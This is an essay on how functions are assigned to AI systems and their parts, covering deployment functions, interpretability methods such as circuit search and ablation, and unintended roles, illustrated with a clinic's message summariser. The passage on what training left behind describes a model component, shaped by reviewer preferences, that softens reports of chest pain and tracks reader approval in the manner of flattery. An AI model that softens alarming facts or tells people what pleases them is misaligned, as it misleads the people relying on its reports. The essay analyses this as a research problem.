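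Watchmakers intend things for the parts of a watch as well as for the whole. A watchmaker puts in a spring believing that it will drive the wheels, so a slack spring is a faulty one. Engineers don't choose in this way what a given neuron or attention head will do. Hurshman drew a sceptical conclusion in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?*, a paper published in the journal Synthese in 2024. As Williams reports the argument in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, it runs from what engineers know to what the parts of a network can be for:

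1. A component has a function derived from its designers' intentions only if the designers have the necessary beliefs about how it works.
2. The inner workings of an opaque neural network emerge in training, and its engineers have no such beliefs about the mechanisms at the level of components.
3. So the components of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intention.

The claim about engineers' ignorance is true of most learned components but not of some other parts. Engineers know why they include attention heads in the architecture and what a separate filter for abusive text is meant to catch. Interpretability researchers form beliefs about particular heads once a network exists, as they did for the six heads that sort jets of particles. Those beliefs come too late to be design intentions, but someone could act on them later, for example by deliberately keeping one head when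 shrinking the network.

If the argument is sound, a learned component can't malfunction by the standard of anyone's design. It could still malfunction by the standard of its training history, and it could still make a contribution in Cummins's sense. The requirement that designers have beliefs about each part is easier to doubt. A cook who adds yeast to make bread rise may know nothing about fermentation, yet the yeast still seems to be there to produce gas.

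### Functions from deployment

Williams rejects that requirement. The programme of ESPP (2026), the conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, lists Williams's talk for 2 July 2026, just before Coelho Mollo's. It proposes an account of functions that come from intentions but reach parts that nobody had in mind. Its argument has five steps:

1. AI systems are artifacts, which people make, deploy and use for their own purposes. Human intentions may therefore help to settle what the systems, and the parts inside them, are for.
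2. Whatever people design a whole AI system for, or deploy it or use it for, is a deployment function of that system.
3. A component has the deployment function F if it contributes to the system's deployment function G by F-ing.
4. An account of the functions that give AI states their content should make room for malfunction, make room for misrepresentation, and be relevant to what researchers are trying to explain.
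5. Training history makes room for malfunction and misrepresentation but serves researchers' explanations less well, whereas deployment functions meet all three requirements.

Williams concludes that deployment functions are better suited than etiological ones to settling what the states inside an AI system represent.

Under the definition for whole systems, the function of the travel agency's chatbot is to answer factual questions, because the agency deploys it to do that, even if engineers trained it only to predict text. Answering "Warsaw" is therefore a failure. This reverses what Williams had argued a year earlier about an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who altered two models' internal estimates of where cities lie and then counted how often the models named the right country. Williams objected that these models had learned only to predict text, so the experimenters should have scored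 them by how probable their answers were. If deployment sets the standard, anyone who uses the models to answer geography questions should count correct answers.

Williams compares components to the minerals in ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because the minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have conceived of these plates, but Williams holds that forming them was the minerals' function, because that is how the minerals contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. Similarly, an attention head could have the function, in the clinic, of carrying the word "chest" forward to the end of a message, though neither the vendor nor the manager has heard of attention heads.

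The analogy shows that a purpose for the whole can give functions to parts its makers don't know about. It is less useful for deciding whether functions come from intention or history. If Roman builders copied the mixtures that had lasted in earlier harbours, the minerals were also there because earlier minerals had formed the same plates. Millikan could then give them the same function without mentioning what the builders wanted.

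Of the three requirements, Williams addresses malfunction first, contrasting deployment functions with Cummins's weaker notion of function. Because the system is supposed to do something, a component that fails to make its characteristic contribution is malfunctioning, not merely playing another role. Similarly, a component that has the function of carrying information about some condition misrepresents that condition if it fails to do so.

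The definition depends heavily on the word "characteristic". It says a component has the function F if it contributes *by F-ing*. A component that doesn't F makes no such contribution, so on a strict reading it never had the function or has just lost it, and the malfunction objection arises again one level down. Avoiding this requires some baseline for what the component normally does.

Within one version of a model, the baseline is easy to find because the parameters are fixed and the parts, unlike valves, don't wear out. A component fails only on particular inputs. If an attention head carries "chest" forward in nearly every message but loses it when the patient misspells it, the head has a characteristic contribution that it sometimes fails to make. The baseline is much less clear between versions. Retraining may spread the old head's work over four new ones, and there may be no fact about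 which of them took over its function. The whole summariser keeps its deployment function through such a change, so an evaluator can still say that the product has failed even if she can't identify the part responsible.

The definition for whole systems also counts the intentions of designers, deployers and users, who may want different things. The patients who falsely mention chest pain are using the summariser to jump the queue, so on a literal reading, queue-jumping is one of its deployment functions. The summariser would then malfunction whenever it left out their invented symptom. Williams could count only the intentions of agents with some authority over the system, but then somebody would have to judge who has that authority.

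Williams thinks history falls short on the requirement of relevance to explanation. Interpretability researchers attribute content to internal states because they want to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. Williams calls these concerns "largely ahistorical". The travel agency's engineers want to know why the chatbot gives customers wrong answers, and they can't tell which part to repair just from learning that the answers were excellent predictions of text.

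### What training left behind

Safety researchers, however, often want to know what training shaped a component to do, especially when that differs from how it is used. Suppose the reviewers who compared answers during training liked a calm tone, so the model acquired a component that softens alarming language. In the clinic, it turns "crushing pain in my chest" into "some chest discomfort", and the nurse moves on to another message. The component is working perfectly relative to training, but relative to deployment it is an obstacle and isn't doing its job.

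The difference affects what an engineer should do next. If she treats the softening as a breakdown, she will look for whatever has stopped working since the last good version and find nothing. Knowing that training rewarded it, she can change the reward or suppress the component. She can also predict that the softening will appear elsewhere, which she would have no reason to expect from the clinic's purposes alone. When the court office uses the same model to condense filings, it may turn threats in a witness statement into "concerns", and the companion app may reassure a user who ought to see a doctor.

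Williams could reply that such facts are valuable as causes and needn't count as functions. A doctor may want to know that a patient's cough began in a dusty workplace without thinking that the cough is for anything. The engineer could likewise say that the component softens language because reviewers liked a calm tone, without claiming that it is supposed to. The talk describes researchers' concerns as *largely* ahistorical, so some may be historical.

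This reply works well for predicting behaviour, but less well for finding out what a state represents. Suppose training selected a state because it tracked how much a reviewer would enjoy an answer, and the clinic now unknowingly relies on it as a sign that an answer is accurate. If deployment alone determines what a state represents, this one represents accuracy and often gets it wrong. But a researcher worried about flattery would learn more from being told that it represents the reader's approval, and does so quite well. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* holds that safety requires understanding how complex AI systems are functionally organised, and advises researchers to borrow methods of discovery from the life sciences. Biologists ask both how an organ works now and how it came to be there. There seems to be no good reason for AI researchers to stop asking the second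 question, however they define a function.

### A role outside everyone's intentions

The summariser's unplanned effect on the order of replies presents a different difficulty. Some failures in this role are also failures in the planned one, since a summary that omits chest pain is a bad summary. But suppose the vendor changes only the style, so that each summary opens with what the patient wants: "Asks for an appointment this week; chest pain since Sunday." The new summaries are accurate and just as short, but the nurses, who scan the first few words of each, no longer notice the chest pain. The patient waits until evening, even though the summariser still does what the vendor and the manager intended.

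One reply is that people can use a thing for a purpose without deciding to. If asked why she had opened one message before another, a nurse would say that the summary mentioned chest pain. That is some evidence that she uses the summaries to choose, even if she has never thought of it as a use. On this reading, ordering the replies had become a deployment function before anyone noticed, and the change of style damaged it. The reply is fairly convincing for the clinic, but it doesn't cover a role that the people involved would not recognise even when asked. For example, the manager might have seen that the inbox looked under control and stopped replacing nurses who left, without connecting this with the summaries.

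History can supply a standard here too, if it includes what happens after the sale. One of Shea's processes is contribution to a system's own persistence. If the clinic renews its contract because urgent patients get quick replies, that effect helps to explain why the summariser is still there, even if the manager knows only that complaints have fallen and doesn't see the connection. But if she renews purely because the tool saves reading time, its effect on the order of replies played no part in keeping it, and history supplies no standard for that effect.

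On the goal-contribution account, which Boorse proposed in the 1970s as an alternative to Wright's, a part's function is what it contributes to a goal of the system it belongs to. A system has a goal in this sense if it tends to reach some state from different starting points and corrects for disturbances along the way, as a body does with its temperature. Maley and Piccinini (2017) developed a related view, on which functions are stable contributions to the goals of organisms. The stability requirement excludes lucky accidents, such as a Bible in a breast pocket that stops one bullet.

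The account fits the clinic because the nurses want to reach the sickest patients first, though they aren't thinking of the summariser when they do. Their corrections show this goal when, for example, a nurse telephones a patient whose message about chest pain has waited an hour and leaves the forms for later. The essay *Autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* argues similarly that a device's mechanisms for compensating for disturbance imply a standard of correctness, even if no designer stated one, because whatever they work to keep stable defines what counts as broken. An evaluator can therefore look for a standard in what people at the clinic put right, without relying on what they say the tool is for.

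By that standard the change of style made the message service worse, but it is harder to say whether the *summariser* malfunctioned. People who live on a dark lane may find their way home by a shop's illuminated sign. If the shopkeeper starts switching it off at midnight, the lane becomes worse for their purposes, but the sign works as well as ever. The goal-contribution account gives a reason to care about the loss of an unplanned contribution, but it doesn't by itself show that the part was supposed to make that contribution. That seems to take something more, such as the clinic telling the vendor that its nurses rely on the first few words, or the manager writing that reliance into a procedure. After that, the same change of style would be a fault.

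Goals can also be bad. A clinic under financial pressure might, without any stated policy, keep its workload steady by making messages tedious to send, and its staff might reverse any change that made the process more helpful. A confusing summariser would reliably serve that goal, and clearer summaries would count as a failure under this account. Anyone who uses the account therefore has to ask whether the goal is worth serving.

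No single account suits every purpose, so one option is to keep several and choose between them according to the question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* already allows functions to arise from learning, design and stabilisation as well as from evolution. Cummins's notion is enough for someone planning to switch off the summariser, because she needs to know what depends on the summariser today. Training history is more useful to an engineer tracing a strange behaviour through three products. A customer who wants a refund will appeal to what the vendor sold, and a patient-safety officer will appeal to the clinic's goal of reaching sick people quickly.

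The danger of this pluralism is that each party can choose the notion under which it did nothing wrong. After the change of style, the vendor can truthfully report that the product works as designed, even as a nurse truthfully reports that it no longer does what she needs. A log entry of "summariser malfunctioned" would not resolve their disagreement. It would be better to record that the summaries still met the vendor's specification but no longer brought chest pain to the nurses' attention, and that the clinic had never told the vendor it relied on them for this. An engineer could then see what to repair, and the clinic could see what to put in its next contract, although the entry would not determine who should pay for the repair.

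## What a part of a network does depends on the task

Suppose the vendor accepts that nurses need to see any mention of chest pain in the first few words of a summary, and asks an engineer to find the part of the model that puts it there or leaves it out. A mid-sized open model such as Qwen3-14B has 1,600 attention heads. She can ablate them one at a time and check whether the mention disappears, but her results will depend on which messages she uses and how she decides that a summary has got worse. Like the summariser, a head contributes to some capacity of a larger system, and somebody has to choose which capacity to study.

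### How researchers find a circuit

A search for a circuit usually has three steps, which Chen, Jin and colleagues set out in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026). Researchers first draw the network as a graph, with a connection wherever one component takes another's output as input. They then define a task by collecting examples of it. Finally, they look for a small part of the graph that accounts for the network's performance on those examples. A common task is to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right word is "Mary". Performance is often measured by how much higher the network scores "Mary" than "John".

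The search is a long series of ablations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a program that tests connections one by one. It replaces the signal on a connection with the signal that connection carried when the network read a scrambled input, and deletes the connection if the output changes by less than a set amount. In one model, the program kept about 4 percent of 80,581 connections. In Cummins's terms, the examples and the score together fix ψ, the capacity to be explained, and the circuit is a proposed explanation, A.

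Whether the same attention heads seem to help or harm a model can depend on how its performance is scored. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave small research models four pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and asked for the label of a fifth pair. Some heads, which Wang calls writers, pushed the model towards the right label, while others, the cancellers, pushed it away. With one model and one family of rules, ablating both groups lowered the model's average preference for the right label but raised its accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. The heads therefore seemed helpful by the first measure and harmful by the second.

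Both results can be true because accuracy depends only on which label the model scores highest. Suppose the model's preference for the right label is −0.1 on one question and +3 on another, and an ablation changes these to +0.1 and +2. The average preference falls by 0.4, but the model now gets both questions right instead of one.

The result of a test also depends on what value replaces a component's output. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked out twelve neurons in a small model that chose between two answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But the preference hardly changed when Yavuz gave the twelve neurons the values they take on other capital questions, because their activity was nearly the same for every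 question. The model's preference depended on these neurons, but they showed no sign of carrying information about particular capitals.

### One chip and three video games

Neuroscientists have long faced the same difficulty when studying damaged brains. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried their field's methods on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers and game consoles. In a simulation of the processor, they forced each of its 3,510 transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether it could still draw the first frame of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. For another 200 transistors, the damage stopped two games, and for 186 it stopped exactly one.

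A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some transistors are specific to the game Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading", since the transistors carry out simple operations such as adding, and a result from one game is unlikely to hold for others. They thought lesions would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

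The lesion data are still correct. One of the 186 transistors helps to explain how the machine starts Donkey Kong, and on Cummins's account this is a function of the transistor relative to the machine's capacity to start the game. The mistake is to include the game in the description of the transistor itself. In Craver's terms, "part of an adder" is an isolated description and "needed to start Donkey Kong" is a contextual one. Only the isolated description would help predict what happens with a fourth game.

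The same question about levels of description applies to language models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines attention heads that help a model tell the senses of an ambiguous word apart. In a model with 14 million parameters, these heads worked poorly when the researchers changed the word's position or part of speech, which suggests that they specialise in something simpler that happens to help with the task. Heads in a model with 410 million parameters worked much better after these changes, so the name "disambiguation heads" fits them better.

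### One neuron, three meanings

Researchers can also keep the component fixed and vary the text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that described historical events and began with a date. In novels, it responded most to sentences about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each collection on its own would have suggested a different, clear meaning for the neuron.

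Neuron 221 was not unusual. The researchers found an average of about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text. They also tested random mixtures of neurons, which nobody would expect to represent anything. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82 percent of these mixtures, compared with 80 percent for real neurons and 14 percent for randomly drawn sentences. A striking pattern is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has its own meaning. These patterns appear partly because each collection covers a narrow range of possible English. Messages to a clinic also cover a narrow range, and might well suggest a fourth meaning for neuron 221.

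Those experiments recorded when a neuron was active but did not test what its activity did. Makou and colleagues searched for circuits and found that they can look more specialised than they are. Their five models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence of unrelated words. The researchers ran the search separately on words at several levels of rarity and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits for rare words had different connections from those for common words, but repeated searches at the same level also returned different circuits. Connections found at one level also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most levels recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

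Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". When they trained small networks to follow two different rules, their tests did detect the difference. So if the engineer finds one set of heads for messages about chest pain and another for messages about rashes, she should try each set on the other kind of message before concluding that the model handles the two kinds differently.

### Heads that change their work

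*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) provides better evidence of a real change of role, because its experiments kept the information fixed and varied only the question. Each prompt states whether three one-way links exist: from A to B, from B to C, and directly from A to C. One instruction asks whether there is a path from A through B to C, and the other asks whether the direct link exists. The researchers nudged an early head's output by a fixed amount and measured the response later in the model. In one model, switching from the path question to the direct-link question more than doubled the early head's effect on one later head, but reduced its effect on the model's overall state in a later layer by about a fifth.

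The researchers then changed the task without changing the prompt. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal state when it had to report the first fact and when it had to report the second. They added this difference partway through the computation, while the written instruction was still to report the first fact. Two models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, reported the second fact instead on all 512 prompts where the answers differed. Random changes to the internal state altered no answers. In each model, two attention heads that the researchers followed had mostly responded to the first fact, and now responded mostly to the second.

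These heads could also be described as having one fixed function, which is to fetch whichever fact the task requires. That description is as legitimate as "part of an adder", but it doesn't help predict much unless one also knows the task. Mohapatra and Bassett predicted how a later head would respond to a change in an earlier one. Using measurements from the matching task condition, rather than an average over both conditions, cut the error by 54 percent in Gemma but only 5 percent in Qwen. Neither head produced the switch alone, since restoring either one to its earlier output undid less than 2 percent of the change in the model's preference.

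One group of Wang's cancellers suppressed the right answer in a number puzzle, supported it when the same model had to supply antonyms, and suppressed it again when the model had to name capital cities. Deleting the group raised the puzzle score in Wang's ablations, but a company that did this could make the model worse at antonyms.

Overlap of this kind is common but partial. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that, in one model that handles both images and text, 18 percent of the heads linked to at least one of eight functions took part in more than one. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports that searches on different relations between words returned different sets of heads, but these sets shared a general component that also worked on other families of relations.

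### Sharing the credit

Ablating one component at a time gives poor results when components can stand in for each other. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, use a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing winnings among players who cooperate. In principle, one starts with every component off, switches them on one by one, and notes how much each raises the score. One repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. The credit of component i among n components is

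credit(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of components already on when i's turn comes, and V is the score.

For example, we could test three heads (A, B and C) in the clinic's summariser on 90 messages that mention chest pain. The score is the number of summaries that also mention it. Suppose all 90 do when C is on with at least one of A and B, and none do otherwise.

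| Order of switching on | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| **Average (credit)** | **15** | **15** | **60** |

If the engineer ablated only A or only B, the other would do its job and the score would stay at 90. She might conclude that neither does anything and delete both, which would remove the chest pain from every summary. The credits of 15 are evidence against that conclusion.

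The credits still apply to only one task. Suppose keeping appointment dates in the summaries requires A and C, and B makes no difference. If 90 messages contain dates, A and C get 45 each and B gets nothing. A's credit has tripled, although A itself has not changed.

Dixit and colleagues applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 blocks called experts, eight in each of its 32 layers. The model uses two of the eight experts in every layer to process each token. There were too many possible orders to test them all, so they sampled 1,000, which still took a powerful graphics processor almost nine days. The tasks were arithmetic, recognising languages and naming capitals. In the early layers, mostly the same experts received credit on every task. In the later layers, credits were similar for related tasks, such as addition and subtraction, but differed sharply between arithmetic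 and language recognition.

They also ranked the experts by their credit for plain arithmetic, then removed some and tested the model on school maths word problems. Removing the 40 highest-ranked experts brought accuracy to zero, so the ranking carried over to some extent. It was less reliable at the bottom. Removing the lowest-ranked expert slightly improved accuracy, but removing the lowest five reduced it by an average of 4 percent, so some experts with little credit for arithmetic were useful for word problems.

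The method is also limited as a way to assess a product, because most of the combinations it averages over are badly damaged networks that no customer will run. A's credit of 15 is a fair share of the work, but it does not predict that removing A from the intact model changes nothing. Dixit and colleagues add that the credits show what each unit contributes but not how.

### When many explanations fit

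A careful search of a network may find many circuits that could each explain how it does a task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned the logical operation XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 different circuits inside it that each got every answer right on their own. The neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. When the researchers widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations.

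Large language models have the same problem. Chen and colleagues found one circuit in the language model GPT-2 for the task with Mary and John, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Both circuits were right every time, but of the 2,351 connections in either circuit, only 96 were in both. The researchers also found a circuit with just three connections, and could still find good circuits after ruling out any one of the three.

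Yavuz used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King (Scar). When Yavuz overwrote twelve neurons with the values they take when the model is asked only who the main character is, three small models answered "Simba". For each question, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons. Overwriting all twelve changed the preferred answer in 28 cases across the three models. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. The neurons chosen for one question had much less effect on other questions.

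Preferring the smallest circuit does not solve the problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable, and Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation. They suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Similarly, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

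Researchers can also propose an algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a device that receives four digits, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if the two checks give the same result and 0 otherwise. For 1, 1, 0, 1, only the first pair matches, so the output is 0. To test whether a network works this way, a researcher can run it on this input and replace the internal state thought to hold the result of the first check with the same state from a run in which the first pair did not match. Both checks should now be negative, so the output should change to 1. If all such swaps have the effects they would have in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

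The test requires a translation between the network's numbers and the steps of the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be as complicated as one likes, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. They also obtained a perfect match between an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task and untrained language models with random parameters. Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only simple, linear translations, but this assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes do not.

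Geiger and colleagues point out that philosophers have faced a similar problem. Early accounts of what it takes for a physical object to compute something required only some mapping between its states and those of the computation, and critics objected that almost anything would then compute almost anything. Philosophers went on to debate which mappings should count. Geiger and colleagues think the most fruitful way to settle this is to look at generalisation and prediction. For the engineer, that means preferring the account that correctly predicts what the model will do with messages she did not use to find that account.

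### Labels that language models write

Large models have too many features for people to name by hand, so researchers use language models to name them. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) mentions an early attempt by Bills and colleagues, who had GPT-4 write explanations of neurons from records of their activity. In the usual procedure, one language model receives passages in which a feature was strongly active, with the relevant words marked, and writes a short label such as "descriptions of pain". A second model receives only the label and some new passages, and predicts how active the feature will be at each word. The label's score measures how closely these predictions match the feature's real activity.

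A label for part of a network can score well on general text and still fail completely in one deployment. Suppose the label is scored on 10,000 web passages, of which 20 resemble messages from patients, and it leads to wrong predictions only on those 20. It is then right 99.8 percent of the time. In a clinic, where every text is a message from a patient, it could be wrong every time. The risk is real, since a label for neuron 221 based on questions about songs would have been useless for Wikipedia.

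The score also doesn't test how a feature's activity affects the output. One feature might carry "crushing pain" into the summary while another softens it to "some discomfort". Both are active when a patient describes severe pain, so both could earn the label "descriptions of severe pain" with an excellent score. The nurses need the first feature but would be better off without the second. Tests on ordinary text may also miss a component's interesting role. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that, in Gemma, the heads that carry a task are among those whose behaviour on generic text is easiest to predict from an average.

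### From the laboratory to the clinic

Suppose the engineer reports that ablating a certain head removes chest pain from the summaries of her test messages. An evaluator can conclude that the head affected this score on these messages in this version of the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists assumptions that a stronger conclusion would need and that researchers often leave unstated. These include that the circuit contains every causal route, that the intervention does not activate dormant routes, and that the score captures the property of interest. The last assumption would be false here if the engineer counted mentions of chest pain anywhere in the summary, because the nurses look only at the first few words.

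She could make the experiment more like the product by using the clinic's system prompt and real messages, scoring only the opening words, and trying more than one replacement value. She could also set some messages aside to test her predictions. A consistent result would be good evidence that the head helps to put chest pain where the nurses will see it. Whether the head has a function in the clinic, in Williams's sense of contributing to what the whole system is for, depends on whether the summariser is for ordering replies. Ablations inside the model can't establish that, so somebody has to study the nurses' work, or withdraw the summariser and see what changes.

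Laboratory findings are more useful for deciding what to test in a product than for showing that the product works well. Suppose a vendor announces that it has found and disabled the component that softens descriptions of pain. The evaluator then has reason to expect improvement on the messages the vendor tested, but she still has to check the finished summaries, because other components may produce the same soft wording, as the two circuits in GPT-2 suggest. If the engineer finds instead that a head loses the symptom when the patient misspells it, the evaluator can send the clinic's product fifty messages about "chets pain" and read the summaries, without access to the model's parameters.

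## Roles that nobody planned

The summariser's influence on the order of replies is an unintended role, which is a contribution an AI system makes to a larger system that neither its designer nor its deployer intended. This definition adds a condition about intentions to Cummins's notion of function, so an evaluator who uses it has to find out what the vendor and the manager intended as well as how messages get answered.

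### Two older distinctions

Sociologists drew a similar distinction long before AI systems were deployed. Merton (1957), in *Manifest and Latent Functions*, argued that sociologists often confused people's reasons for a practice with its consequences, although the two vary independently. The manifest functions of a practice are the consequences that people intend and that help a specified unit, such as a person, a group or a society, to adapt. Its latent functions also help the unit adapt, but people neither intend nor recognise them. For example, the Hopi hold ceremonies to bring rain. The ceremonies don't bring rain, but they gather the scattered members of the group for a shared activity and may strengthen its identity. An observer who asked only whether the ceremonies bring rain would dismiss them as superstition and miss these social effects.

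Merton's industrial example is closer to the clinic. At Western Electric's Hawthorne works, researchers spent about two and a half years testing whether lighting affected output. Output rose when they brightened the light, when they dimmed it, and among workers whose lighting they left alone. They asked only later how the experiment itself was affecting the workers' relations with one another and with the people in charge. The economists Steven Levitt and John List recovered the lighting data and found little of this pattern in a reanalysis published in 2011, so the story is poor evidence about what raises output. It still illustrates how a team can spend years measuring only the effect it set out to find.

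Merton's definition is too narrow for an evaluator. A latent function has to be unrecognised, so the summariser's role in ordering replies would stop being latent as soon as a nurse remarked on it. It also has to help the unit adapt, which leaves out harmful roles. (Merton called harmful consequences dysfunctions.)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Beth Preston holds that artifacts have both proper functions, which come from a history of copying, as in Millikan's theory, and system functions, which are contributions to a larger whole, as in Cummins's theory. A plate's proper function is to hold food, but plates also serve as saucers for potted plants, and a stack of them can press water out of tofu. Juvshik, in *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, similarly distinguishes a chair's standard function of seating one person from its accidental function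 as a doorstop.

Preston insisted on keeping both notions. Shaw (2016) recounts in *Pluralism, Pragmatism and Functional Explanations* that Millikan had tried to stretch the historical notion to cover new uses, such as sea turtles digging holes with flippers that evolved for swimming. Preston replied that the history was meant to provide a standard for what a thing is supposed to do. If merely using a thing for something gives it a proper function, the standard loses its force. The nurses' habit can therefore give the summariser a system function without making the tool defective whenever it serves the habit badly.

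Preston also points out that people can intend to put a plate under a plant only where both plates and potted plants exist. The nurses' habit likewise depended on an inbox that listed the summaries in a column. But whoever puts the plate there does intend that use, so "system function" doesn't mean "unintended role".

### What an unintended role is not

Several other things that happen in the clinic are easy to mistake for an unintended role.

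| | In the clinic | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| **Side effect** | The vendor's servers use electricity for every summary | It doesn't help to explain how messages get answered |
| **Failure** | A summary leaves out the patient's main complaint | The tool falls short in a job it already has |
| **Deliberate misuse** | A patient invents chest pain to get a quick reply | It is a single act, done knowingly against the clinic's wishes |
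| **Function creep** | The manager uses the summaries to count complaints, and later to set nurses' bonuses | The deployer chooses each new purpose |

One event can belong in two rows. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, cite records showing that the Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial-recognition searches in one year, which made false matches more likely. This looks like misuse by the police, but Raji and colleagues also count it as a failure of the product, because designers can anticipate such use and add warnings or error messages. Misuse can also grow into an unintended role. If hundreds of patients invent symptoms and the nurses start discounting any mention of chest pain, the lying has become part of how the message service works.

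Function creep is the concept closest to an unplanned role. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, quotes the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, who defines it roughly as a change in a data system's proper activity that people hardly notice as it happens and can later dispute. For example, a company might install a system to control who enters its grounds, then use it to record attendance, and then to check whether workers are wearing masks. Kornweitz objects to treating such changes as exceptions, since companies build these systems to be repurposed. This is even more true of general-purpose language models. But it matters whether somebody chose the new purpose. Someone at the company decided to record attendance, and an evaluator can ask that person why, whereas nobody at the clinic made an equivalent decision.

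### Three tests

Tests of contribution, dependence and persistence help to establish that a system has a role, before anyone asks who intended it.

A system passes the contribution test if an accurate account of how the larger system around it works has to mention what it does. People's hopes and fears about what it does don't count. The United Nations World Food Programme keeps a database called SCOPE of people who receive food aid. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company with ties to intelligence agencies, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would take them for American informants. According to the Programme, Palantir had no access to the personal data. Kornweitz describes the feared role as a hypothetical function with real effects. On the contribution test, SCOPE had no role in informing American agencies, because it passed them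 nothing. The announcement of the partnership was what put the workers in danger.

The same test rules out what Preston calls phantom functions. People keep making fertility talismans, for example, although a talisman can't make anyone fertile. An evaluator could truthfully say that a talisman reassures its wearer, so the test often changes how she describes a role.

For the dependence test, she asks who would have to act differently, or would be worse off, if the contribution stopped. This excludes contributions that nobody relies on. The servers' heat warms their room, but if it stopped, nobody would look for another source of heat. Dependence comes in degrees, because people often have a substitute. It can also be missed entirely. For example, removing either of the two attention heads alone changed nothing, because each could do the other's job.

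The persistence test excludes arrangements that don't survive ordinary changes, such as a busy week or a new member of staff. A chair that holds a door open during one delivery has been useful, but it hasn't acquired a role in the building. There is no standard length of time, since a habit among nurses may take weeks to form, while trading programs could form one within minutes. The test is also less demanding than Wright's and Millikan's theories, because the effect needn't be the reason anyone keeps the system.

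The summariser passes all three. Only the summaries explain how a message about chest pain gets answered before older ones. The nurses have stopped working through the inbox in order, and a patient who writes in the afternoon relies on a summary that she doesn't know exists. Persistence is the easiest of the three to misjudge. If a nurse who joined in spring picked up the habit from her colleagues, the arrangement has outlasted the circumstances in which it began. If only one nurse works this way, and replies go back to order of arrival whenever she is on leave, the summariser has this role only during her shifts.

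### Unintended by whom?

The vendor and the manager didn't intend the summariser to set the order of replies. The nurses intend it in a sense, since they look for alarming words on purpose, but none of them decided to adopt a new system. The patients don't know about it. If the manager finds out and writes the habit into a procedure, it becomes a deployment function. If she finds out and does nothing, everyone recognises the role but she still hasn't adopted it, a case Merton's terms don't cover. Recording who intended a role, and since when, is more useful than permanently labelling it "unintended".

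The company that trains a general-purpose model may have no particular intention about clinics. Its silence tells us little, so the deployer's intention matters more. (Product law has its own rules about the purpose a maker states and the misuse it should foresee.)

ELIZA is probably the most famous example of an unplanned role, and its designer and users disagreed about its role. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the program in 1966 to study conversation between people and machines. It looked for keywords in what a person typed and rearranged the sentence by fixed rules, so "I am unhappy" might produce a question about how long the person had felt that way. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can ask about anything without seeming ignorant.

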